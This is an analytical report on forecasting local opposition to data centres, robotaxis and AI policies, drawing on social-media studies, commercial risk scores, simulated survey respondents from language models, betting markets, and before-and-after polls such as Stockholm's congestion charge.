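The largest recent study of online opinion about data centres, *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026), covers 798 Reddit posts and 102,328 comments. A language model classed 31% of the posts as against data centres, 12% as in favour and 57% as neither. Posts against data centres drew 8.5 times as many comments as posts in favour, and the gap in volume widened over 86 weeks.

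Among posts that took a side, 72% were against, the same share Gallup found in March. The match is probably a coincidence, because the researchers told the model to class any news of a rejected data centre as "against". That rule also makes the count a poor early warning, because some of the posts counted as opposition would appear only after a council had blocked a project.

The posts also contain little information about particular places. The most popular phrases came from three stories, including Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national pause on construction and a Wyoming project that would use five times as much power as the state's residents. The reasons for opposition are more useful, since a developer can do something about secrecy, for example, before the first hearing. About 43% of the opposing posts concerned water, electricity and other resources, while 34% concerned secrecy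 and disputed approvals.

None of the study's research questions concerned whether posts predict what happens to a project. No other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested such predictions for data centres, robotaxis or AI products on cases that the researchers had not used to build their method.

Local talk about data centres goes together with local conflict over them. In a poll reported in Climate Power's *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026), 35% of voters were hearing a lot or some about data centres in their own community, and those in counties with contested projects were hearing the most. Because the poll was taken only once, it can't show whether the talk came before or after the disputes.

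Formal public comments take more effort than posts and are written for a known audience. *Repertoires of Contention* (2026) describes a campaign against renewing the air permit for Greenidge, a power plant in New York State that mines bitcoin. The state received more than 3,883 written comments. Opponents used software to map comments from people who had agreed to disclose their location, and the map showed overwhelming opposition to renewal. The state refused to renew the permit in 2022, but the plant kept running while its owner appealed. Activists had asked people to argue that the plant broke the state's climate law, so the number of comments partly reflected how well the activists had organised. That makes the number useful for forecasting resistance, but the comments should not be treated as a poll.

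### Risk scores for counties

Several companies sell developers forecasts of local reaction to their projects. One of them, Heatmap, markets Heatmap Pro as a way to predict support for or opposition to clean energy projects and data centres, down to the zip code. The forecasts use political, economic, demographic and environmental data, and Heatmap advertises more than 50 sources. Customers also get reports on the objections residents are likely to raise and the messages most likely to persuade them.

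A competing product, Transect's *Pulse*, relies more on what people are saying. It combines news, petitions, posts on X and Reddit, and local Facebook groups into a positive, mixed or negative rating for a county or town, and adds new sentiment data every week. Transect uses likes, group membership and signatures to judge the size of the opposition, so the rating includes some of the actions that take people the least effort. PVcase's *Data Center Community Sentiment Layer* gives each county a favourability score.

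All three are commercial products, and none of their product descriptions gives an accuracy figure. The scores may still be good, but a buyer cannot tell whether a county marked high risk has a 20% or an 80% chance of a dispute, or whether the score predicts disputes better than the base rate.

A simple, fair test would be for the company to publish its scores for every county on one date, wait a year, and report how many projects in each risk group met organised resistance. A buyer could instead ask for the scores from a year ago, as long as the company saved them at the time and has not recalculated them since.

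Old data is a particular danger for these models. Heatmap found that the number of data centres facing opposition in sparsely populated, Republican-voting counties rose from 28 to 123 in six months. A score based on earlier disputes could easily have rated many of those counties as low risk.

### What wind farms add

Opposition to wind farms has a longer history, and there is a published method for measuring it. In *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues (2023) matched almost 36,000 news articles to wind projects from 2000 to 2016. They found opposition to 17% of 1,184 projects in the United States and 18% of 231 in Canada. Support for wind power is typically above 80% in national polls, and the median protest in the United States had 23 people. A few opponents could evidently start a dispute where most people may have had no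 objection.

Some features that a developer could check in advance went with more opposition:

| Feature of US projects | Opposed | Not opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Average capacity | 110 megawatts | 70 megawatts |
| Average number of turbines | 60 | 39 |
| White share of local population | 89% | 81% |
| Hispanic share of local population | 6% | 13% |
| Some community ownership | 19% | 28% |
| Local Republican vote | 68% | 67% |

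Differences like these improve a forecast less than one might expect. The figures imply that about 12% of projects with some community ownership met opposition, compared with 18% of the rest. Region made more difference, but even in the Northeast only 31% of projects met opposition. Community-owned projects may also differ in other ways, so offering residents a share would not necessarily reduce opposition from 18% to 12%.

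The racial pattern was the strongest in the American data, but its meaning is less clear. Stokes and colleagues suggest it may reflect differences in political participation and resources. Inside Climate News' *Is Race a Major Factor Behind Opposition to Wind Farms?* reports that experts disagree about its significance.

The wind study's original list favoured projects close to completion and missed 25 of 42 opposed projects in a Columbia University report. Developers had cancelled or stalled most of these. The researchers looked for features associated with opposition in their own data but did not report how well those features predicted opposition to later projects. The usual alternative in this field is to measure local opposition by votes against the politicians responsible, according to *Is local opposition taking the wind out of the energy transition?* (2024). Those votes come too late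 to help a developer choose a site.

In Heatmap's polling, people who strongly oppose clean energy are also the most likely to oppose data centres, which suggests some overlap between the two kinds of dispute. Forecasters can reasonably use the wind results to choose questions to ask about a site, but the percentages probably don't apply to data centres, because opposition to them has grown so quickly.

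### A monitoring routine for one project

In a hypothetical town with 8,000 registered voters, opponents of a data centre need 800 valid signatures to force a referendum. Monitoring there should begin before the company announces anything. In March 2026, Data Center Watch cited early opposition to a $3 billion project in Appomattox County, Virginia, as an example of resistance that starts before the permit stage.

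The first task is to record how many people normally attend a zoning meeting and how often residents normally complain online about new buildings. Then one person should spend a few hours each week reading council agendas, the local newspaper, public community groups, court filings and the town clerk's list of petitions. That person should also attend every hearing.

| Stage | Threshold | What to do with the forecast |
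|---|---|---|
| Talk | 20 different residents post against the project within two weeks | Leave it alone, but run a local poll |
| Organising | A named group holds a meeting, or 25 residents oppose the project at a hearing | Treat the project as contested, with about a 25% chance of cancellation |
| Commitment | Opponents hire a lawyer, raise $10,000, start a legal petition or run a candidate | Raise the chance to about 50% |
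| Formal challenge | Opponents file 1,040 signatures, 30% more than they need | Forecast the vote itself, using a poll with the ballot text |

The 25% and 50% figures come from Heatmap's counts of contested projects in 2025 and 2026. The thresholds are untested judgements. Twenty-five people is close to the median size of a wind protest, and the 30% margin allows for invalid signatures, which caused the Van Wert petition to fail. The thresholds for posts and attendance would need to be higher in a larger town, but a lawsuit matters just as much in a city as in a village.

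This routine will raise many false alarms. Suppose a company watches 100 sites, 13 of which become contested. If the second threshold catches 80% of those, which is about EMBERS's recall, and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the company will get about 19 alarms, nine of them false. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a poll and a few conversations, but an alarm would be a bad reason to abandon a site.

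Missed disputes will do more harm than false alarms. Among the opposed American wind projects, 68% faced a legal challenge, but only 37% faced a physical protest whose size a newspaper reported, so someone who watched only for crowds would miss many disputes. Opponents may organise in private groups or at church. A sudden rise in electricity bills could also prompt a petition within a week in a town that had shown no opposition. Automated searches can fail without anyone noticing, as EMBERS did in Portuguese, so somebody should check each month that the software has found a meeting they already know about.

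Monitoring can also cause the resistance it is meant to detect. Muthiah and colleagues warn that governments could abuse systems like EMBERS, and a company could do the same on a smaller scale. Transect offers to identify individual supporters and opponents of a project. Forecasters can apply the thresholds above using only counts of public acts, without recording names. If a file on named residents leaked, it would give opponents a new grievance.

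## Asking language models, experts and betting markets

Before a company announces a project, it has no petitions to track, and polling the town would reveal the plan. It can still put its questions to a language model, people who know local politics or a crowd of forecasters, and get an answer from any of them within days. How far to trust an answer depends on how well earlier answers matched what people later said or did.

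### How simulated respondents work

Simulated respondents are language models prompted to answer survey questions as particular kinds of people would. A researcher usually starts with real people's records from an existing survey and turns each one into a short description, or persona, such as a 58-year-old homeowner in rural Ohio who votes Republican and has no degree. The model answers a survey question as each of a thousand or more personas, and the researcher tallies the answers as if they came from interviews.

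The method became popular in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early language model, descriptions of people from the American National Election Studies. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that GPT-3's answers had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with the real data. A correlation this high is not very impressive here, because anyone who knows which party an American supports can usually guess their vote.

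Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas, each from one real person in the European Social Survey, and compared two models' simulated answers to 15 questions with that person's own answers. The simulated answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the typical answer for each profile, but only at 0.26 to 0.28 with the actual person's answer. The persona also accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. Real people with the same age, job and values disagree a lot, and the models mostly left that disagreement out.

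A forecaster of backlash needs to find unusual people. Suppose that 5% of the residents who fit a persona would collect signatures. If the model always returns the typical answer for that persona, the simulated town will contain no organisers. Running the model again doesn't fix this. In the European test, repeated runs added only 12% as much variation as real people showed beyond what their personas explained.

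### Tests that rule out memory

Language models learn from news stories and research papers, which may include the results of the survey a researcher wants to simulate. A model could then match those results by recalling them instead of predicting them. A fair test needs questions that nobody had answered when the researchers recorded the model's predictions.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ran such a test on an annual survey of Baltimore and its suburbs. They used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 people who had taken part in 2025, giving it each person's demographic details and answers to 258 questions. On 8 July 2026, before the new interviews began, they registered predictions for 22 new questions. They then checked whether the simulation had put the questions in the right order, for example from the highest average answer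 to the lowest. A rank correlation of 1 means the simulated and real orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Order of the 22 questions by | Simulation against the survey | One half of the human sample against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| How much answers varied | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
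| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The result for average answers is useful, since two simple statistical methods based on the 2025 survey scored only 0.22 and 0.19. The median error was six points on a 100-point scale, but some errors were much larger. For example, the simulation estimated that 64% of residents had opened a window in the previous 24 hours, when only 37.5% had.

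The failure on ideology is harder to judge because conservatives and liberals in Baltimore barely differed on these questions, and even two halves of the real sample agreed only weakly. Training the model further on the 2024 survey raised the correlation to 0.54, but training it on the 2025 survey left it at 0.11, so further training isn't a dependable remedy. The questions were also about local businesses, walking and windows rather than AI, and a company entering a new town won't have 258 earlier answers from each resident.

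Forecasts made before an election also test a model's predictions, because it can't have memorized the result. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, researchers drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 states and used an OpenAI model to estimate their votes five weeks before election day. The simulated margins had a root-mean-square error (which gives extra weight to large misses) of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The simulation had the right winner in nine of the 14 states, and the polls in ten.

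Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The gap between the simulation and the polls is also modest. The simulation leaned 5.7 points too far towards Republicans, and the polls leaned 3.8 points the same way. Without those leans, the errors would have been about 6.0 and 5.1 points, and 14 races are too few to establish a difference that small. But elections are close to the best case for the method, because Verasight had adjusted its personas to match the 2024 results. For a town that has never voted on AI, there are no similar results to match.

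### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar groups

Simulated polls do much worse on subjects that pollsters have rarely covered. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models and live news did not help, and increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Printing the usual margin of error for 5,000 interviews, about 1.4 points, beside a simulated result would badly mislead readers.

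Results for particular groups are worse still. In the same tests, the error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the model pulled every group towards an even split. Pew Research Center compared simulated samples with real survey results and found the opposite fault. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulations tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to show some answers as nearly universal. They gave a poor estimate of the public mood overall and were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults, according to Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*

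*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models understated the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, so a forecaster can't correct the results with a single factor. Using the survey's overall average for each group would have been more accurate than using the models' answers. Errors were larger for people with less education or lower incomes, people without work, and racial and ethnic minorities. Poor rural towns are therefore likely to be among the harder places to simulate, which matters because many data centre disputes have been in rural areas.

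Personas may even make a model's estimates less accurate. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes an attempt to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans. Simulating individuals from demographic personas produced three times as much error as asking the model for an overall result. A company that wants a model's estimate might as well ask directly, "What percentage of people in this county would oppose the plan?"

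Someone who asks a language model for a percentage shouldn't be reassured if it gives the same one next week. Jahn and colleagues generated 21 simulated datasets about plant-based meat with three models and collected three human samples over the same weeks. According to *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), the simulations became good at reproducing their own earlier results but not equally good at reproducing people's.

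### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models have a better record at predicting which version of a message or policy will do best. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026). A 2024 draft reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the measured effects in 70 survey experiments. The correlation was at least as high for experiments that were still unpublished when the model's training ended, so memorized results don't explain it.

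Bafna and colleagues note, though, that the predicted effects were too large. Suppose a model predicts that burying the power lines would cut opposition to a project by ten points and that a wider strip of trees would cut it by four. If its predictions are typically double the true effect, the real figures are five and two. The developer still learns to test burying the lines first. But if the project needs an eight-point drop in opposition to survive a referendum, a developer who takes the prediction at face value would expect burying the lines to be enough, when it probably wouldn't be.

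Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, separates prediction from measurement. Recht, a computer scientist, is sceptical of simulated respondents but does not object to predicting an election without talking to anyone. He also points to new work by Eva Vivalt in which language models predicted the results of randomised trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. On Recht's view, a model's forecast of a referendum can be judged like any other forecast once the votes are in. But a simulated statement that "62% of residents are worried about noise" cannot be checked against a later event, and a council that relied on it would be claiming to have consulted people it never asked.

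### Using a model on a new AI rule

Most of the conditions under which simulations fail apply to a new AI rule. Few people have thought about it, pollsters have published little, and opinion may be moving quickly. In Change Research's polls, for example, support for local data centres roughly halved in the year after March 2025. A model trained on material from early 2025 could have matched the polls from that time very well and still been useless for forecasting a vote in 2026.

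*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) criticises researchers for checking simulated answers against survey answers and rarely against what people do. In a survey by Battiston and colleagues, only about one in 14 of the people who said they would sign a petition clicked through to it. A simulation that perfectly reproduced the survey's answers would have overstated signing just as much.

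It therefore makes sense to use language models early in drafting a policy. A ministry drafting age checks for chatbots could ask a model for the 20 most likely objections, then ask it to rank ten drafts by how much resistance each would meet. It could then put the best three drafts and the most common objections to real people. It should also save the model's predictions and compare them with people's answers, since a few dozen of its own questions will give it better evidence of the model's accuracy than the supplier's marketing.

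### What officials think voters want

Local politicians can misjudge what their constituents think, even though they seem better placed than a language model to guess. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron compared the guesses of 3,765 American state politicians with estimates of opinion in their districts on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans made the larger errors. One likely reason is that Republican citizens contacted legislators more often.

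Pilet and colleagues later interviewed 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and found that a majority also overestimated how right-wing their voters were. Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, studied lobbyists, civil servants, journalists and other unelected insiders in the United States. These insiders' guesses about public opinion were about as inaccurate, but did not lean to the right overall. They tended to assume that the public agreed with them.

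It isn't obvious which way these errors would push an official's guess about local opposition to a data centre. Most Republicans and most Democrats oppose having one nearby, so an official who overestimates how conservative a town is won't necessarily underestimate its opposition. A councillor who wants the tax revenue may assume that residents want it too. One who has just sat through an angry hearing may conclude that the whole town is furious. The second mistake is probably common too, since the median American wind farm protest had 23 people.

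Giving officials better data might not help them judge public opinion more accurately. Kalla and Porter offered 2,346 American legislators access to figures on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked, and those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards.

AI experts may be prone to the error that Furnas and LaPira describe, because their views differ so much from the public's. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. An expert who assumed that most people roughly agreed with them would be far off. But the survey didn't ask experts to guess what the public thought, and an expert who reads polls may guess quite well.

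Officials are more useful as a source on their own intentions. In Franklin Township, Indiana, a planning commission voted 8 to 1 to recommend rezoning land for a Google data centre. At least 17 of the 25 councillors then publicly opposed the plan, and Google withdrew minutes before the council's final vote, according to *Data Center Investors Face Growing Risk From Local Opposition* (Painter, 2026). Counting the councillors' public commitments would have given the right forecast. This method works less well where councillors stay quiet, or where voters can overrule them, as they did in Wilmington.

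### Forecasting platforms and betting markets

The forecasting website Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. These sources have an advantage over most experts because they produce dated probabilities that anyone can score against the outcome.

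On the day of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, betting odds implied a chance of more than 75% that the country would stay. That forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.56, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. One result can't show that the odds were unreasonable, since a 75% favourite should lose one time in four. But it is a reason not to treat a market price on a referendum as inside knowledge.

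Skilled forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, gave 2.3%, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so the two groups' Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The question was about AI's ability rather than public resistance, but people rarely organise against a system before it reaches them, so forecasters who expect AI to arrive later than it does will tend to expect the backlash too late as well.

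Public betting markets are poorly suited to local disputes. A referendum in a town of 8,000 will attract few traders, and a developer with a billion dollars at stake could move the price with very little money. Long waits for a result also distort prices. If savings accounts pay 4% and the market pays no interest, someone certain that Ohio will vote on a data centre ban in a year has no reason to pay more than about 96 cents for a contract that will then pay $1.

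One problem with a betting market on a petition is that traders can make the petition succeed. In Trenton, Ohio, 128 signatures were enough to force a vote under the looser reading of the city charter, so anyone who had bought the contract cheaply could have collected the signatures in a weekend.

A company can get much of the benefit of a crowd by privately asking several people who know the county, such as a former councillor, a reporter and a planning lawyer, and averaging their answers. Each should write down a probability before hearing the others. Suppose they give 10%, 30% and 80% for a petition that then fails. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, an average of about 0.25, but the average forecast of 40% scores 0.16. The average forecast never scores worse than the average of the forecasters' scores, though some forecasters may beat it, as two did here.

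### Two early forecasts of a backlash

In the early 2020s, a Twitter user informally polled their followers on how likely a strong, organised backlash against AI was within 20 years. Of the 1,106 people who chose a probability, about 69% put it above 20%. These followers were mostly American men with degrees, so the result is weak evidence of what other people expected.

By the definition of backlash used here, the event happened within a few years. Anyone who said 20% or less would score 0.64 or worse. But someone in the 69% who said 21% would score 0.62, so the poll doesn't show that most respondents were right. The poll also didn't define "strong", and someone could reasonably argue that a vote against a building is not a vote against AI.

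People predicted the backlash more accurately than its causes. They expected unemployment, deepfakes and unease about humanlike machines to set it off, and several thought the issue would soon divide the parties. Four years later, in 2026, much of the organising was about land, water and electricity, and majorities in both parties opposed data centres near their homes.

In a more specific forecast for investors on 16 January 2026, Painter of the research firm Capstone predicted that developers would meet more local pushback that year, which they did. This was a fairly safe prediction because cancellations had quadrupled in 2025. The Uptime Institute's similar prediction in late 2024 was harder to make because cancellations were still rare. Firms remind people of the predictions that came true, so a search for old forecasts will tend to find accurate ones.

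Painter also expected rural counties to be more likely to impose moratoriums, while officials in places with many data centres would keep approving them but add conditions. The pattern broadly held. Opposition grew quickly in sparsely populated, Republican-voting counties, and all seven moratoriums on the November ballot were in Maine, a largely rural state. But roughly six in ten American counties lie outside metropolitan areas, so most county moratoriums would be in rural counties even if location made no difference. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's highest concentration of data centres, could not have imposed one anyway, because state law requires it to judge each application on its merits.

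The prediction about legal powers did worse. Under Home Rule, local governments can pass laws independently of the state, while under Dillon's Rule they have only the powers the state explicitly grants them. Painter judged Dillon's Rule counties safer for developers because they would follow state policy, and gave Washtenaw County in Michigan as an example. The state backed the data centre in the county's Saline Township, which went ahead. But the forecast classified whole counties, and elsewhere in Washtenaw, voters in Augusta Township overturned a rezoning and the utilities authority in Ypsilanti halted new services for data centres.

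Texas, another of Painter's examples, shows a different weakness. The forecast was right that counties there had little power to block projects. But state policy reassures developers only while the state wants data centres, and in November Texans elected a governor who had promised to halt new approvals.

Nobody can give Capstone's forecast a Brier score, because it contains no probabilities and no threshold for "more likely". A scorable version would be "There is an 80% chance that counties under Dillon's Rule will adopt fewer than a quarter of the county moratoriums passed in 2026". To judge whether that forecast took skill, a reader would also need to know what share of the counties with proposed data centres were under Dillon's Rule.

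## Judging whether resistance will fade or grow after the start

Even a forecast with a clear threshold can be wrong if it relies on a survey taken before the policy starts. In autumn 2005, a few months before Stockholm began charging drivers to cross into the inner city, 34% of people with an opinion said they would vote for the charge. In a referendum in September 2006, after a seven-month trial, 53% voted for it.

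Resistance can fade because the loss people feared doesn't happen, because they notice benefits, or because they get so used to the new arrangement that removing it would feel like a change. It can grow because the harms turn out to be real, because an accident occurs, or because opponents win somewhere and others copy them.

### Stockholm's trial and referendum

Stockholm's congestion charge trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Drivers paid up to €2 each time they crossed the boundary on a weekday, and at most €6 a day, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges*. Eliasson (2014) recounts in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* that the Green Party had demanded the trial in return for supporting the national government, although Stockholm's mayor had promised voters there would be no charge. Opponents proposed a referendum because they expected to win it, but politicians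 scheduled it for after the trial. By then, traffic across the boundary had fallen by about 22%.

Eliasson compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote:

| Survey | Yes | No | "Certainly no" | Don't know | Yes, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 38% | 50% | 41% | 11% | 43% |
| Autumn 2005 | 30% | 59% | 46% | 10% | 34% |
| April 2006 | 48% | 43% | 35% | 8% | 53% |
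| December 2007 | 52% | 28% | 16% | 19% | 65% |
| 2010 | 50% | 25% | Not asked | 20% | 67% |
| 2011 | 57% | 27% | 14% | 15% | 68% |

Support was lowest just before the start. For a forecaster of backlash, the "certainly no" column matters most, because those are the people likely to organise, and their share fell by more than two-thirds. Many opponents seem to have lost interest without changing sides. Between April 2006 and December 2007, "no" fell by 15 points, but "yes" rose by only four and "don't know" by 11. (The 2007 survey covered only the city, where support ran about three points higher than in the whole county.)

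Eliasson's data give little support to the usual explanation, that drivers changed their minds when they saw the queues shrink. Beliefs about the charge's effect on congestion changed little, and by 2010 were back to roughly their 2004 level. Support for the charge more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who thought it had no effect. Among those who paid it often, support rose from 15% to 53%.

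Eliasson thinks it helped that feared problems such as overcrowded trains did not occur, but doubts that this was enough. Status quo bias may also have helped. Before the start, drivers gave more weight to the fee than to the time they would save. Once they had the faster journey, they may have given more weight to losing it than to getting their money back. Newspaper coverage also became more positive. The share of negative articles fell from 39% before the trial to 22% during it, while the share of positive articles rose from 3% to 42%.

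The first survey has to take place before the start, because a pollster can't reconstruct such a shift afterwards. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but when asked again in 2007 about 2006, only 13% said so.

Edinburgh voted on its proposed congestion charge before it was due to start, and a clear majority rejected it, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*. Because the charge never started, there is no survey of opinion afterward. Before-and-after studies leave out schemes that opponents stopped, so they probably make fading resistance look more common than it is.

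### New York's congestion charge

New York began charging most drivers $9 to enter lower Manhattan on 5 January 2025. In December 2024, Siena College found that city voters opposed the charge by 56% to 32%. In March 2025, it found that they supported it by 42% to 35%, a 31-point swing in the margin.

Much of that swing may come from the wording. The December question was about the governor's decision to introduce the charge. In March, people chose between keeping it and letting President Trump end it (Streetsblog NYC, *Siena Poll*, 2025). In a poll published by the Partnership for New York City, a business group, about a month after the charge began, 27% of voters in the state supported it and 47% opposed it, yet 59% said Trump should allow it to continue. When Quinnipiac asked directly about support in March, 41% were in favour and 54% against (Streetsblog NYC, 2025).

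Comparing the city with the whole state partly accounts for the change in wording, because both groups heard the same two Siena questions. Statewide, opponents led by 22 points in December and by seven in March, according to Streetsblog Mass (2026). That 15-point swing was about half the city's, so living with the charge probably changed some minds. But naming Trump in the question may also have had more effect in a heavily Democratic city.

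The worst predictions about congestion pricing did not come true. Trump had said that businesses would flee, but Kessler (2026) reports in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap* that traffic in the zone was moving 11% faster after 600 days. Kessler's organisation campaigns for the charge, so its list of benefits probably leaves out some drawbacks.

### Smoking bans

Researchers have often surveyed people before and after smoking bans took effect. The table uses figures from *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* and *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand*.

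| Ban | Group | Support before | First survey after | Later survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French restaurants | Non-smokers | 79.5% | 89.8% | 94.0% |
| French restaurants | Smokers | 52.8% | 77.4% | 87.9% |
| New Zealand pubs and bars | Everyone | 56% | 69% | – |
| New Zealand pubs and bars | Smokers | 22% | 42% | – |

In both countries, support rose most among smokers, the people who had to change their behaviour. But support in New Zealand was already rising before the ban, and it almost doubled between 2001 and 2005. At its pre-ban pace, it would have gained about three of the 13 points anyway.

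Other bans seem to follow the same pattern. *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places* (Boderie, Sheikh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 107 reports on smoking bans in places such as parks, cars and shared housing, and found that support generally increased after a ban began. But 67 of those reports asked only about hypothetical bans, so at most 40 could show what happened after a real one started. A forecaster can reasonably expect support for a ban to hold or rise, but the gain may be smaller than the one among French smokers.

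People can also come to accept a rule even as they grow more convinced that it has drawbacks. *Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions* followed 220 bar workers in Ireland. The share who thought the smoking ban was necessary for workers' health rose from about three-quarters to over 90%, although more of them also agreed that it kept customers away.

### Cases where opposition grew

French drivers had paid a carbon tax for more than four years when they revolted against its next increase. Familiarity probably did little to reduce opposition because the cost kept rising, whereas Stockholm's drivers could get used to a fixed charge.

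American opposition to local data centres also grew, by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys between the spring and summer of 2026. But most of these opponents don't live near one, so the growth may resemble the drop in support for Stockholm's congestion charge before it started. Only surveys of the same towns before and after a data centre opens could show whether opposition later fades.

Opposition to data centres may have spread partly because residents learned from each other's victories. Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first referendum against data centres in April 2026, and dozens of places voted in November. However, rising hostility across the country could explain both the first vote and the later ones.

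### Views of robotaxis after service began

The best evidence of resistance to an AI deployment fading comes from San Francisco, because a local political group asked voters there the same question twice. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that support for driverless passenger services rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%. The reason supporters gave most often was that the cars were safer than human drivers.

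Robotaxis were already on the streets when the first of those polls was taken, so it doesn't show what people thought before the start. Cruise's cars were still causing trouble at the time, and GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes the early scepticism partly to Cruise. Cruise then left the market, so some of the gain may reflect the departure of a bad operator. A city with only one operator might not see the same recovery.

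Waymo's own failures have not brought the hostility back. In December 2025 a power cut left hundreds of its cars stuck at junctions, and the company later recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. Yet in a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 voters, republished by Mass Transit, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% called them a bad thing, and 39% had mixed feelings.

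Los Angeles residents seem less receptive to autonomous vehicles. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* reports that only 9% of county residents rated them safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. Waymo was already operating there when the survey ran between February and May 2026, but only 5% of residents had used such a service in the past year.

People in Austin, where Tesla first launched its Robotaxi service, may have turned against the company. A poll by a campaign group critical of Tesla found that 73% of respondents there thought Tesla should not operate the service, compared with 65% in Houston and 60% in Dallas, according to Fox 4 News. There is no earlier poll to show whether Austin residents used to view Tesla's service more favorably.

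Comparisons between places that favour the industry have the same weakness. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that 52% of people in Waymo's service areas think robotaxis should be legal, against 34% elsewhere. But Waymo chose those cities, and it had good reason to start where people already viewed robotaxis favourably.

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults using a looser definition of comfort and found that 72% of riders were comfortable, compared with 21% of non-riders. Nervous people avoid the cars,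 so the experience of riding can't explain the whole gap.

Even if riding in driverless vehicles did make people more comfortable with them, national opinion would move slowly. About 7% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents had taken a ride. If that share tripled and every new rider became as comfortable as the existing ones, the share of all adults who felt comfortable would rise only from 25% to about 32%. The national trend is also not clearly upward. In Gallup polls reported by the Miami Herald, the share who considered driverless vehicles the safest option fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in October 2025.

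In some places, pollsters can still measure opinion before paid driverless rides begin. In January 2026, 62% of British adults told YouGov (2026) that fully driverless cars should not be allowed on the roads, and 20% said they should. Wilson (2026) reports in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* that Torontonians would let Waymo test its cars only with a human driver at the wheel. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* that Minneapolis is considering requiring paid human monitors in the cars. If pollsters repeat the British and Canadian questions a year after paid rides begin, they will have better evidence than San Francisco's.

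### Why use and approval can part

Americans became more worried about AI as chatbots spread, which suggests that exposure does not reduce opposition to AI in general. Gallup reports that familiarity with AI rose in every age group by 2026, and so did negative views. Among adults under 30, the share who said AI does more harm than good went from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

Many people who want more AI regulation also use AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026, 65% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. At least 32% of adults must therefore be in both groups.

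People can consistently use chatbots and still fear AI, because they decide whether to use a chatbot by what it will do for them today but judge AI policy by what AI will do to everyone. An accountant who fears for the profession gains nothing by giving up the software while colleagues keep it. Using a chatbot also can't settle fears about jobs or loss of human control, since those concern what later systems might do. By contrast, Stockholm commuters could find out within a few weeks of the congestion charge starting whether the trains were overcrowded.

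Batur and Pendyala found that about three-quarters of people want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and that robotaxi riders want this as much as everyone else. A company can therefore win over its customers without reducing the demand for rules.

### The thermostat model of opinion

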